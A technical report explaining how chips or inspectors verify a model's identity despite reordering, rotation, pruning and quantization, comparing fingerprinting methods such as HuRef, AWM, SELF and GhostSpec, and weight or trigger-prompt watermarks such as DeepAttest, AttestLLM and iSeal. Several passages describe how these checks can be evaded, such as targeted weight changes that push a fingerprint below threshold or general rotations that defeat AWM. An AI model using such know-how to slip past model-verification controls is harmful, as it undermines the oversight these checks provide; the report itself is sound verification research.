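A chip running a reordered model multiplies matrices of the same sizes, in the same sequence and with the same kernels, as a chip running the original. It takes the same time and moves the same amount of data. An observer can't tell from these operations which order is the original, and the original order was itself arbitrary because training started from random numbers.

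Reordering or rotating neurons leaves small rounding differences, but these aren't useful for detecting the change. Reordering changes the sequence in which the neurons' contributions are added, which can change the last digits of the output, but so can different hardware or batch sizes. Rotation also requires the chip to store new numbers, and rounding them to BF16 changes the weights by about 0.2%, far less than four-bit quantization does.

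Some compression tools leave visible signs. The conversion matrices in *SliceGPT* and the run-time rotations in *QuaRot* are extra operations that an inspector could find in the code. Gains that are all exactly 1 suggest that someone has folded them. These signs indicate that a rotation probably took place, but they do not identify the model.

### Recovering the order from a reference copy

An inspector with a reference copy of the network can easily undo a simple reordering. The inspector compares the input weights of each neuron on the chip with those of each reference neuron and picks the closest match. In the reordered small network, the first neuron has input weights (0.94, 0.06). Its cosine similarity is 0.82 with reference neuron 1, -0.17 with reference neuron 2 and 1 with reference neuron 3, so it must be neuron 3. A layer of 11,008 neurons needs 121 million comparisons, which a data-centre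 GPU can make in well under a second.

In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024) tested this method on nine image and video networks. They shuffled one layer of each network, also altered the weights, and counted how many neurons the method returned to their original positions. The method did much worse on YOLOv5, which detects objects in images, than on the others.

| Alteration | Correctly placed, eight networks | Correctly placed, YOLOv5 |
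|---|---|---|
| Noise as large as the weights | 100% | 76% |
| Noise seven times as large | 39% to 100% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning for 10% of the original training time | 100% | 100% |
| Quantization to four bits | 98% to 100% | 85% |
| Quantization to two bits | 10% to 100% | 56% |
| Removing the smallest 91% of weights | 98% to 100% | 66% |

In most cases, the method could still recover the neurons' order after the network had become too inaccurate to be useful. For example, when quantized to two bits, every image classifier got at least 87% of its answers wrong, yet the method still placed all the neurons correctly in most of them. Pruned YOLOv5 is the exception that should worry an inspector, because the method misplaced a third of its neurons even though the network worked almost as well as before.

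De Sousa Trias and colleagues tried three ways to handle reordering without the reference weights, but none was practical. One was to sort neurons by the size of their weights, which would give every copy the same order. In their example layer, however, some neurons' weights differed in size by only about 0.00001, so quantization changed the ranking. They also looked for a single input that would make every neuron respond differently. After 1% more training, that input identified only 10% of the neurons. Using a separate input for each neuron worked, but storing those inputs took more space than storing the model.

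Cosine matching also ignores the size of a neuron's weights. De Sousa Trias and colleagues rescaled weights in a vision network until it stopped detecting pedestrians, yet every cosine remained exactly 1. They recommend also comparing the lengths of the weight vectors. This catches the tampering, but it would also flag a neuron that an operator had rescaled harmlessly. The inspector has to check the input and output weights together to tell these cases apart.

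These experiments do not show how well the method would work on a language model whose residual stream has also been changed. Reordering the stream shuffles the entries in each neuron's list of input weights, so even matching neurons would look unrelated. The inspector would first have to recover the order of the stream, or use a measure that ignores it. After a general rotation there is no order to recover, because each new entry is a mixture of all the old ones.

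## Comparing weights in ways that ignore reordering

An inspector can handle reordering by multiplying matrices together so that it cancels out, reversing it before comparing the weights, or comparing only quantities that it cannot change. All three methods test whether two models share an origin, so they are better suited to enforcing a ban than to checking a licence.

### Products that cancel the reordering

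For the small network, an inspector can multiply each neuron's input weights by its output weight and add the results:

0.45 × (0.52, -0.31) - 0.62 × (-0.18, 0.77) + 0.28 × (0.94, 0.06) = (0.609, -0.600)

Multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weights and summing over the neurons gives a total that does not change if an operator reorders the neurons or rescales one of them. For a whole layer, this total is the matrix product W_1W_2.

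Reordering the residual stream still changes that product, because it shuffles the rows and columns. In *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues remove this effect with a matrix X, whose rows are the embeddings of chosen tokens. They compute three products for a block:

M_a = X QK^T X^T, M_b = X VO X^T, M_f = X W_1W_2 X^T

If P reorders the stream, X becomes XP and Q becomes P^TQ, so their product is XPP^TQ, which equals XQ. Matched changes to Q and K, or to V and O, cancel in the middle of the products. The invariant terms' cosine similarity (ICS) is the cosine similarity between one model's products and another's. HuRef uses only the last two blocks, so it compares six matrices per model.

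The comparison has to use the same tokens for both models. Zeng and colleagues tokenise a large standard text corpus with the model's vocabulary, discard tokens that never appear, and keep a fixed number of the rarest that remain. The first step removes tokens that a derivative model has added, and the second tends to keep embeddings that later training has barely changed.

A dishonest accuser who is free to choose the tokens could pick ones that make unrelated models look similar. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) searched for tokens that would make Llama-2-7B look like the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B, and raised the similarity from 28% to 95%, measured on a compact summary that HuRef derives from the products. A specification should therefore fix the token list before anyone names a suspect model.

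Ten derivatives of LLaMA-7B had an ICS of 91% or more when compared with it, and four models with separate origins had 3.2% or less. Heavier changes to a model lower the score much further. Zhang and colleagues list an ICS of 50% for Chinese-LLaMA-2 and 35% to 61% for six pruned Sheared-LLaMA models.

HuRef also lets developers who refuse to show their weights prove their model's ICS with a particular open model. They publish a commitment to the weights and then give a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes the ICS without revealing the weights.

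Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use the product M = W_1W_2 without the embeddings. They first subtract a part that all trained models tend to share:

R = M - (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, d is the width and I is the identity matrix. Subtracting this part cut the similarity between unrelated small models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The method then computes the cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices for each pair of blocks, finds the best matching of blocks, and averages the scores.

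In tests on language models with 30 million weights, the method perfectly separated derivatives from independent and distilled models. The derivatives included copies with up to 70% of their weights pruned and copies quantized to six bits. The method ran 76 times as fast as the nearest method that also withstood rewriting. But the two models must have the same width and depth, and the method fails if the residual stream is reordered, because nothing on either side of M cancels the new order.

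### Centered kernel alignment

Reversing a rearrangement before comparing is harder, because an operator may have both changed the stream and rotated Q and K. *AWM* reverses only the changes to the stream, then compares the matrices using centered kernel alignment (CKA). This score ignores the rotation because it compares the relations among a matrix's rows instead of the individual entries.

For a matrix A with m rows, the table G = AA^T holds the product of every row with every other row. If T is a rotation of the columns, the table does not change:

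(AT)(AT)^T = ATT^TA^T = AA^T

CKA centres the table by multiplying it on both sides by J, the identity matrix with 1/m subtracted from every entry. It does the same to H = BB^T, the table for the second matrix, and takes the cosine similarity of the two centred tables, with each read as one long list:

CKA(A, B) = cos(JGJ, JHJ)

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and multiplying A by a constant does not change it. A and B may have different numbers of columns, but their rows must correspond.

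The small network's input weight matrix has rows (0.52, -0.31), (-0.18, 0.77) and (0.94, 0.06). Rotating each row by 90 degrees changes the first to (0.31, 0.52). Comparing the old and new matrices position by position gives a cosine of exactly 0. The rotation preserves the dot product of every pair of rows, such as -0.332 for the first two, so CKA is 1.

Ordinary CKA gives unrelated matrices high scores. Each row's product with itself is positive, so every table has a diagonal of large positive numbers, and any two tables look somewhat alike. For two random matrices with m rows and n columns, the score averages about n/(m + n), which is 0.5 for square matrices. AWM uses an unbiased version that sets the diagonals to zero. If g_i and h_i are the sums of row i in the two resulting tables, and g and h are the totals of all entries, it computes

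U(G, H) = [sum of G_ijH_ij + gh/((m - 1)(m - 2)) - 2(g_1h_1 + … + g_mh_m)/(m - 2)] / (m(m - 3))

The final score is U(G, H)/√(U(G, G) × U(H, H)). It can range from -1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated matrices. Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuned models scored about 356 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair with the correction, but only 18 above it with ordinary CKA.

### AWM step by step

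AWM needs the embedding matrix and the Q and K matrices of both models.

1. It finds the tokens that both vocabularies contain and keeps only their rows in the two embedding matrices.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every column of one trimmed matrix and every column of the other. Each column belongs to one entry of the residual stream, so a width of 4,096 gives 16.8 million scores.
3. It ignores the signs of these scores and pairs the columns so that the total is as high as possible. The pairing gives the order of the stream, P.
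4. It checks the sign of the score for each pair. A negative score means that the operator has flipped that entry, so the signs give S.
5. It applies P and S to the rows of the reference model's Q and K, and compares each matrix with its counterpart using unbiased CKA.
6. It averages the sizes of the scores over Q and K in all blocks.

The Hungarian algorithm performs step 3. Suppose column 1 scores 0.9 with reference column A and 0.8 with B, while column 2 scores 0.85 with A and 0.1 with B. Taking the highest score first pairs 1 with A and leaves 2 with B, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, for a total of 1.65. It doesn't have to try every order, but its running time grows roughly with the cube of the width.

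Step 5 works because, by AWM's theorems, the only differences left once the rows match are a constant factor and a rotation of the columns, and CKA ignores both. If one model has fewer blocks, AWM scores every possible pair of blocks and runs the Hungarian algorithm again to match them. AWM needs little overlap between vocabularies. In every category of derivative that Zeng and colleagues tested, 100 shared tokens were enough.

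### AWM's results and HuRef's failures

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs of a base model and its derivative, ten for each of six kinds of change. One kind is upcycling, which splits or copies a model's feed-forward layers into several parts to make a "mixture of experts", where each token uses only a few of the parts. They also tested 90 unrelated pairs, made by pairing ten independent models of about seven billion weights with one another and doing the same with ten of about 13 billion.

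AWM separated the two groups perfectly. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5%, between two generations of OpenLLaMA. Two older methods did worse on the same pairs. The table shows the share of derivatives that each method detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Change to the base model | AWM | ICS | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Continued pretraining | 100% | 50% | 60% |
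| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Adding images, video or sound | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Upcycling | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Pruning | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| All 60 pairs | 100% | 87% | 43% |

ICS failed to distinguish five derivatives from unrelated models, giving them about the same scores as unrelated pairs. Three had gone through long continued pretraining: Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, the last on 5.5 trillion tokens. The others were Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, listed in the test as pruned from Llama-3-8B. ICS also gave unrelated pairs higher scores than AWM did, up to 12%.

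AWM's perfect result depends on one narrow margin. The paper reports most scores for derivatives in standard deviations above the average for unrelated models, and one standard deviation works out to about 0.28 percentage points. Converted to percentages, Qwen2.5-Coder scored about 38% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%, but Llama-3.2-1B scored only about 4%. An inspector who set the threshold at 5% to be safe would miss Llama-3.2-1B. Ninety pairs drawn from 20 models are also too few to estimate how rare false positives would be among thousands of models.

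The AWM paper also tests altered copies of five well-known models, made by reordering the stream, flipping signs, multiplying by constants, and rotating Q and K. Every copy scored 100%. The 60 derivatives include no category for quantized models, but quantization should lower the score only slightly once the inspector has unpacked the weights. For random weights with a relative rounding error e, unbiased CKA would fall to about 1/(1 + e²), which is 0.99 for evenly spaced four-bit levels.

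### Singular values

The third approach needs no alignment and no tokens. Multiplying by a matrix stretches space by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and those amounts are the matrix's singular values. For example, a 2 by 2 matrix with singular values 3 and 1 turns a circle into an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. Rotating the circle beforehand or the ellipse afterwards doesn't change the ellipse's shape. In general, R_1MR_2 has the same singular values as M for any rotations R_1 and R_2, including those that only reorder entries or flip signs.

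**SELF** uses the singular values of QK^T, which matched changes to Q and K leave unchanged. It also uses the eigenvalues of Q^TK, the factors by which the matrix scales vectors whose direction it doesn't change. A matched change turns Q^TK into M^T(Q^TK)(M^T)^-1, which has the same eigenvalues. SELF keeps the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight blocks and scales each list of 256 to length 1. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their 4,096 numbers. Zhang and colleagues count distances below 24 as a match.

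The derivatives tested stayed within that limit, and the nearest unrelated model was at 34.5. Qwen2.5-Coder, which ICS missed in AWM's test, was 21.0 from its base. On LeafBench, which has 65 models from seven families, SELF identified 97.9% of derivatives at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 88.8% for ICS. SELF's main failure was a merged model with only a small share of TinyLlama.

SELF's quantization results are hard to interpret. The four-bit and eight-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B were both at a distance of 0.0041 from the original model, and those of Llama-2-7B were both at 0.0156. Evenly spaced four-bit rounding makes errors about 17 times as large as eight-bit rounding, so the two versions of each model should be at different distances from the original. The measurements may not have captured the rounding at all.

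Pruning brought derivatives closer to the limit. Models with individual weights set to zero were at distances of about 3, but Sheared-LLaMA models ranged from 9.8 to 23.3. Deliberate attempts to change the fingerprint had less effect. Reordering the stream of a smaller model, or making matched changes to its Q and K, moved the fingerprint by less than 0.03. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B to move its fingerprint away from the original, but the distance stayed below 17 even after the model had become much worse at predicting text. When they trained it to imitate Qwen2.5-7B's fingerprint, it ended up about 6 from the original and 53 from Qwen.

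**GhostSpec** covers every block and adds the singular values of VO. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, limit the comparison to the largest values, and the number they keep depends on the matrix's effective rank. Their extended version, *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), gives the formula. If p_1 to p_n are the singular values divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(-(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_n log p_n))

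A matrix with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2, and one with singular values 3 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.75. GhostSpec rescales the singular values it keeps so that they run from 0 to 1, then compares two blocks by averaging the squared differences between their values. It matches the two models' blocks in order, with a penalty for each block it skips, and converts the result to a similarity between 0 and 1.

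Copies of Llama-2-7B with 50% or 70% of their weights pruned scored about 0.97, and two Sheared-LLaMA models scored about 0.9. Reordered and rescaled copies scored 0.98, the same as ordinary fine-tuned ones. The tests did not cover quantization. Wang and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to change its singular values and report that this was difficult to do without hurting performance.

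On 55 pairs, GhostSpec achieved an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means catching every related pair and flagging no unrelated one. This score is optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on those same pairs. GhostSpec also gave high similarity scores to some unrelated pairs, with 0.50 for Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B and 0.78 for Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. Those scores matter for the paper's best-known case, a dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu-Pro-MoE derives from Qwen2.5-14B. GhostSpec gave that pair 0.93, and Wang and colleagues say that confirming the connection would take further evidence.

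**The gate-matrix method** reduces a model to eight numbers (He, Chen and colleagues, *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, October 2026). It computes the effective rank of each block's gate matrix from the matrix's largest singular values, usually 64 or 128 of them, then divides the blocks into eight groups by depth and averages the ranks in each group. It compares two models with linear CKA, which for two single columns of numbers is their squared correlation.

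Halving the number of weights in Qwen2.5-7B left a similarity that rounds to 1.00, and removing six of Mistral's 32 blocks left 0.92. GPTQ quantization gave 0.93 at four bits and, oddly, a lower 0.91 at eight. Both scores are close to the threshold of 0.9 that He and colleagues used in a larger test of 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs. In that test, the method caught 90% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the others. The false positives may occur because eight numbers that follow similar trends with depth can easily correlate.

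Small deliberate changes can also defeat this method. Random noise 2% the size of the gate weights had almost no effect, but changes of the same size aimed at the fingerprint lowered the similarity to 0.65 and raised perplexity by 12%. A gentler version lowered the similarity to 0.89, just below the threshold, and raised perplexity by only 3%.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that coarse summaries of the weights often fail to tell models apart, so it combines singular values with the directions in which a matrix stretches space. The directions add detail, but they turn when an operator rotates the stream, so an inspector would have to undo the rotation before comparing them.

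### What a general rotation does to each method

To apply a general rotation R to the stream, the operator also has to fold the gains into the next matrix, which affects even the methods that ignore rotations. Q then becomes R^T diag(g) Q. R doesn't change the singular values of QK^T, but folding changes them to those of diag(g) QK^T diag(g). The inspector can correct for this by folding the gains into the matrices of both models before comparing them. The table assumes the inspector has done this, and it follows from the definitions.

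| Method | Rescaled pairs in Q and K | Reordered stream | One rotation for the whole stream | A different rotation in each block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury | Valid | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ICS | Valid | Valid | Valid | Fails |
| AWM | Score can fall | Valid | Fails | Fails |
| SELF | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| GhostSpec | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Gate matrices | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |

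A single rotation R across the whole model doesn't change ICS, because R and R^T cancel when XR is multiplied by R^TQ, just as they do for a reordering. If each block has its own rotation, the embeddings' rotation no longer matches those of the last two blocks, so they don't cancel.

AWM fails at step 3 because a general rotation leaves no order to recover. CKA then compares rows that do not correspond. An inspector could repair this by replacing the pairing with orthogonal Procrustes, a standard calculation that finds the rotation that best maps one matrix onto another. That rotation is UV^T, where UDV^T is the singular value decomposition of E^TE_new, and E and E_new are the reference and suspect embeddings. For a stream of width 4,096, the repair needs at least 4,096 shared tokens instead of 100. It would also have to handle separate rotations in later blocks.

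SELF has passed one practical test on rotated models. Zhang and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B with SliceGPT, which gives each block its own rotation. SELF's distance stayed below 24 even at 25% pruning, where the model predicted text worse than a much older type of network.

### Running the comparisons on a chip

The methods differ greatly in how much reference data a chip would need. These sizes are for the 6.7-billion-weight example model, at two bytes per number, and assume ICS uses 4,096 tokens.

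| Method | Data to store per reference model | Parts of the running model it reads |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 2.4 GB | Embeddings, and Q and K in every block |
| Thakur and Khoury | 1.1 GB | Feed-forward layers in every block |
| ICS | 200 MB | Embeddings and the last two blocks |
| GhostSpec | Up to 0.5 MB | Attention layers in every block |
| SELF | 8 KB | Q and K in the first eight blocks |
| Gate matrices | 16 bytes | Gate matrices in every block |

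AWM takes less than 30 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, which is acceptable for a check at startup. But it has to run separately for each reference model, so a list of 1,000 banned base models would take 2.4 terabytes of storage and up to eight hours of comparisons. With SELF, the chip computes one fingerprint and compares it with 1,000 stored fingerprints, which together take up eight megabytes. Computing the singular values for the fingerprint should take seconds to minutes on a data-centre chip. A sensible design would therefore use SELF to pick a few candidates and run AWM only on those, although it would miss any derivative that SELF failed to match to the right base model.

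If a model is split across eight chips so that each holds a strip of columns from a matrix W, the singular values of W cannot be found from those of one strip. Each chip can instead multiply its strip by the strip's transpose, and adding the eight results gives WW^T. The eigenvalues of WW^T are the squares of W's singular values, and CKA can use the same sum as its table. If each chip holds a few whole blocks instead, the choice of method matters more. A chip that holds only late blocks could not run SELF by itself, because SELF separates models well using the first eight blocks but fails on the last eight, where some derivatives are further from their base than unrelated models are.

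These scores all identify a family of models but don't show which member came first. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on answers from its own larger model, and SELF measures a distance of only 4.8 between the two. If an authority banned DeepSeek's version and added its fingerprint to the list, chips would also refuse to run Meta's original and most of Llama's other derivatives. To single out DeepSeek's version, an inspector could align the suspect model with Llama-3.1-8B, subtract Llama's weights, and check whether the differences match those from DeepSeek's training.

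## Watermarks put into the weights before release

The comparisons so far depend on features that training happens to leave in a model's weights. A developer who cooperates can deliberately add a mark that is easier to recognize, called a watermark, before releasing the model. A watermark can also carry information that a test of descent misses, such as which customer received a particular copy.

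Many researchers call these watermarks fingerprints. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "fingerprint" only for features a model already has, and classes anything deliberately embedded as a watermark, whatever its inventors called it. An inspector reads some watermarks from the weights and others from the model's answers to secret prompts.

### Writing bits into sums of weights

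Uchida and colleagues set out the basic method in 2017. For each bit of the message, the developer picks a secret list of multipliers, one for every weight that will carry the mark. Multiplying each weight by its multiplier and adding the products gives a single number, and its sign is the bit:

bit j = 1 if X_j1 w_1 + … + X_jn w_n > 0, and 0 otherwise

The secret lists form the rows of a matrix X, so the sums are the entries of Xw, a projection of the weights w. During training, an extra penalty pushes each sum towards the sign that encodes its bit of the message, while the ordinary training goal keeps the model accurate.

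The small network can store one bit. Suppose the secret multipliers for its nine weights are -1, 1, 1, 1, -1, -1, 1, -1 and -1. Multiplying each weight by its multiplier and adding the results gives -0.11, so the bit starts as a 0. To change it to a 1, the developer adds 0.02 times its multiplier to each weight. The weights become (0.50, -0.29, 0.47, -0.16, 0.75, -0.64, 0.96, 0.04, 0.26) and the sum rises to 0.07. The output for the input (1, 0) moves from 0.4972 to 0.4846. If the developer writes the mark during training, the other weights can adjust to make up for such shifts.

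A mark is easier to hide in a longer list of weights. With 4,096 weights and random multipliers of 1 and -1, the sum typically starts about 64 times as large as a typical weight and can be positive or negative. If the sign is wrong, changing every weight by about 3% of a typical weight moves the sum equally far to the other side of zero. Four-bit rounding adds random noise about a tenth as large as the weights, which moves the sum by only 6.4 times a typical weight and leaves the bit intact. If each of its bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an unmarked model has about a one in four billion chance of matching a 32-bit message.

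### DeepAttest: checking for a mark before running a network

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepAttest*, built this kind of mark into a check that a device performs on its own networks. They had a commercial purpose: a manufacturer could sell devices that run only the networks it has marked for them. The manufacturer prepares a network as follows:

1. It gives each device a random code, which had 31 bits in the tests. It turns the code into a target vector f by adding a secret direction for every 1 and subtracting one for every 0.
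2. It picks a layer and averages each input's weights over all the layer's neurons, which gives a shorter list w.
3. It fine-tunes the network to reduce the sum of its ordinary error L_0 and the distance between the target and the projected weights: L = L_0 + γ × mean squared error(f - Xw). The strength γ was 0.1, and the fine-tuning took five passes through the training data.
4. It stores the code and the secret matrices in the device's trusted execution environment.

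The device checks a network when it starts, when the operating system reports a change to the network's memory, and whenever a secure timer runs out. It pauses the network, copies the marked layer into the trusted execution environment, computes Xw and reads the code. If even one bit is wrong, it stops the network. The weights are stored in a shuffled order that only the manufacturer knows, so an attacker who overwrites part of the memory cannot easily avoid the marked blocks. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the blocks are marked, an attacker who overwrites more than 4% of the memory has at most a 10% chance of missing every marked block.

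Tests of the design used four image classifiers, the largest of which was 277 megabytes. Marking changed the networks' accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. A check after every 100 images increased running time by an average of 7.2% on an Intel CPU and 4.4% on a GPU. The GPU figure comes from a simulation because no GPU had a trusted execution environment at the time.

Even a little random noise in the marked layer produced wrong bits, so the device rejected the network. This is probably because the device reads a bit as 1 only if its score is above 0.85, close to the intended score of 1. Chen and colleagues count these rejections as a success because they want to block any network that has been tampered with. The check is therefore close to a same-bits test, but it covers only the marked layers.

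A signed hash also shows that a copy is permitted, and it detects any change without altering the weights. It is also safer, because a device that checks signatures needs only a public key. A DeepAttest device holds the secrets the manufacturer used to write the mark, and anyone who extracted them could mark a network the manufacturer had never approved.

**AttestLLM** (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models on phones and similar devices. It trains each layer so that the layer's output for certain secret inputs encodes bits, about 20 per layer. After every 100 tokens, the device picks a few layers at random, runs the secret inputs through them inside a protected region, and stops the model if any bit is wrong.

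The tests covered six models with one to 15 billion weights, each in four-bit and eight-bit versions. The device recovered every bit from the marked models, and the checks slowed them by 8% to 9% on average. Unmarked models matched between 56% and 81% of the bits, while random guessing would match half. A rule that required only 80% of the bits to match would therefore sometimes accept unmarked models. Requiring every bit to match is much safer, because even at 81% per bit, a layer with 20 independent bits would pass by luck less than 2% of the time, and four layers would almost never all pass.

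The strict rule also makes quantization a problem. When Zhang and colleagues marked a one-billion-weight Llama model only before quantizing it to four bits, 97% of the watermark bits survived, but one layer in eight failed the rule. They solved this by adjusting the weights again after quantization. Fine-tuning every layer of a marked eight-billion-weight Llama model made every layer fail, although 85% of the watermark bits were still correct.

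### A message in the order of the neurons

A developer can also mark a model without further training by storing a message in the order of its neurons, which can be changed without affecting the outputs. *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to give each distributed copy of a model its own identifier, with enough identifiers for ten million copies.

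The scheme has one slot for the order of the residual stream and two in each block, one for the order of the feed-forward neurons and one for the order of the attention heads. A Llama model with 32 blocks therefore has 65 slots. Someone may later disturb a few of them, so Luan and colleagues add redundancy to the message with a Reed-Solomon code.

Such a code treats the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at many points. For instance, the message (3, 2) defines the line 3 + 2x, whose values at x = 1 to 5 are 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Any two of those values are enough to recover the line and so the message. (Real codes use a finite set of numbers with its own arithmetic.) If k symbols of message become n stored symbols, the decoder can recover the message as long as

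2E + S ≤ n - k

where S is the number of symbols known to be damaged and E is the number of wrong symbols that look valid. A wrong symbol costs twice as much because the decoder also has to find it.

To write an identifier, the developer

1. encodes it as one symbol per slot,
2. converts each symbol into an order for that slot's neurons or heads, and
3. rearranges the weights accordingly.

Step 2 uses only derangements, which are orders that leave nothing in its original place. Three neurons have two derangements, (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), so the small network could store one bit. A layer of 11,008 neurons has far more, but the scheme uses only 16.8 million of them, spaced evenly through a numbered list. If someone reorders the layer again, the new order will almost certainly not be one of those 16.8 million, so the decoder can detect that the slot is damaged. Damage is most likely to be missed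 in attention heads, because there are few of them, but even with 16 heads, a random reordering has less than a one-in-a-million chance of looking valid.

For five of the six models tested, the whole identifier fits into a single symbol, so k is 1. The decoder can then recover the identifier of a 65-slot model even if 64 slots are damaged, as long as it can detect which ones.

#### Reading the message back

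The developer reads the orders by comparing the marked model with the original weights. For each slot, an assignment step like the one in AWM pairs the neurons of the two models so that the total distance between their weights is as small as possible:

minimize |W'_1 - W_σ(1)| + … + |W'_d - W_σ(d)| over all orders σ

W_i holds the original weights of neuron i, and W'_i holds the weights now in position i. Luan and colleagues prove that this finds the right order if the two most similar original neurons are more than twice as far apart as the largest change to any neuron. In the small network, the two most similar neurons are 1 and 3, whose input weights are 0.56 apart, so the order is certain to be right if every neuron's input weights have moved by less than 0.28.

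Some harmless rewrites of the weights would distort the distances. The method rescales the rows of both matrices to the same length, which cancels any rescaling of the residual stream. It also determines the order of the heads from V, because matched changes to Q and K do not affect V. With these precautions, it recovered every order correctly after random rescaling and rotations of Q and K. A general rotation of the residual stream would need a further correction to make the distances meaningful.

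#### Results on six language models

Luan and colleagues watermarked three Llama 3 models, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Ministral 8B, which raised perplexity by at most 0.001. The watermarks also changed the most likely next token in about 1% of cases for most models and almost 8% for Gemma, because of rounding in 16-bit arithmetic.

They then altered each marked model in 13 ways, including quantization to as few as two bits, pruning of up to 70% of the weights, and low-rank fine-tuning on up to 100 million tokens. Across these 78 tests, only one slot in one model was misread, after the longest fine-tuning, and the code corrected the error. The marks remained readable even though that fine-tuning had badly damaged the models' performance.

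In a harsher test of error correction, the researchers scrambled as many slots as the code can tolerate, and the decoder recovered the identifier in all two million trials on each of two models. When they scrambled every slot, the decoder could not recover the identifier, but it never returned another customer's. Damage to one customer's copy is therefore unlikely to cause an innocent customer to be blamed for a leak.

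Marking took between 1.4 and 16 seconds, and reading the mark took between seven seconds and four minutes. Reading it requires the original weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes for an eight-billion-weight model in BF16, so the method suits a developer investigating a leaked copy better than a chip checking a model before running it. A list of approved hashes would also need an entry for every customer's copy, unless the chip first restores the original order.

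### What reordering does to marks that depend on position

*NeuPerm* (2025), a defence against malware hidden in weights, relies on the same freedom to reorder neurons. An attacker can store a program in the low-order bits of a model's weights, which barely affect its answers, and have other software read those bits in order. Reordering the neurons scrambles the bits and destroys the program, but the model still works.

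Reordering neurons does the same to a watermark that assigns a fixed multiplier to each position. If the third neuron of the marked small network moves to the front, the output stays at 0.4846, but the secret sum changes from 0.07 to -0.61 and the bit flips from 1 to 0. DeepAttest is partly protected because it averages over the layer's own neurons, so their order makes no difference. Reordering the layer's inputs would still scramble the list w.

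If a model's neurons have been shuffled, an inspector with a reference copy can restore their original order and then read a mark that depends on position. This does not recover a message encoded in the order of the neurons, because reordering every slot overwrites it. An honest operator who routinely shuffles downloaded models to destroy malware would therefore also erase an identifier stored this way.

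### Marks read by querying the model

A developer can also watermark a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret, unusual prompt. An inspector later sends that prompt and checks the answer. Changes to the weights that preserve the model's outputs, such as reordering or rotation, can't affect this kind of watermark.

| | Read from the weights | Read by querying |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | DeepAttest, order-coded marks | iSeal, Prompt2Fingerprint |
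| What the inspector needs | The weights and a secret key, and for order-coded marks the original weights | The secret prompts and a way to send them |
| Effect of reordering neurons | Can destroy the mark | None |
| Where the operator could mislead the inspector | By supplying weights that the chip is not using | By sending the prompts to another model, or changing the answers |

**iSeal**, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, is meant for legal disputes in which a suspected thief runs the model and outsiders can only send it prompts. A registration authority gives the developer a secret key and a set of texts. The key determines the weights of a small encoder, which turns each text into a scrambled prompt. The developer then fine-tunes the language model to reconstruct the text from the prompt, with added Reed-Solomon redundancy. To test a suspect, a judge sends a scrambled prompt, decodes the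 answer and measures how much its wording overlaps with the original text. The judge and the authority don't need to see the developer's weights.

Prompts made with a wrong key never triggered the mark. The mark remained readable after Xiong and colleagues deleted, added or replaced words in the answers, because the judge checks for similarity instead of an exact match. In the full version of *iSeal* (2025), four marked models with 7 to 13 billion weights kept the mark in 100% of tests after fine-tuning on the 52,000 instructions used to train Alpaca, compared with 73% to 76% for an older method.

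However, the mark lowered average scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The score fell by one point for two of the four models, by three points for Llama 2 7B, and from 64% to 55% for Mistral 7B. The Mistral result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as minimal.

**Prompt2Fingerprint** (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes it faster to give every customer a different mark. iSeal needs a new round of fine-tuning for each mark, which took five minutes for a 13-billion-weight model. Prompt2Fingerprint instead trains a generator network once for each base model, which takes 25 to 120 hours on one GPU. The generator takes a description such as "if you receive this trigger, output this phrase" and produces the two thin matrices of a low-rank update in a single pass. The developer adds the update to the model to give it the described behavior.

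The researchers tried 300 new descriptions on each of 15 models with up to seven billion weights. Between 96% and 100% of the marks worked at full precision, and between 94% and 100% after quantization to eight bits. They also fine-tuned ten successfully marked copies of each model, and 146 of the 150 kept their marks.

These rates depend on a lenient definition of success. For each mark, Chen and colleagues collected 100 answers to a prompt with the trigger and 100 to a prompt without it. They counted the mark as working if a statistical test found a difference, at the 5% significance level, in how closely the two groups resembled the target phrase, so the model never had to produce the exact phrase. An unmarked model would pass about 5% of the time if its answers to both prompts were equally similar to the phrase, and more often if the wording of the prompts affected that similarity. A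 licence check would need a stricter rule, such as exact answers to several triggers, and these results don't show how many marks would pass it.

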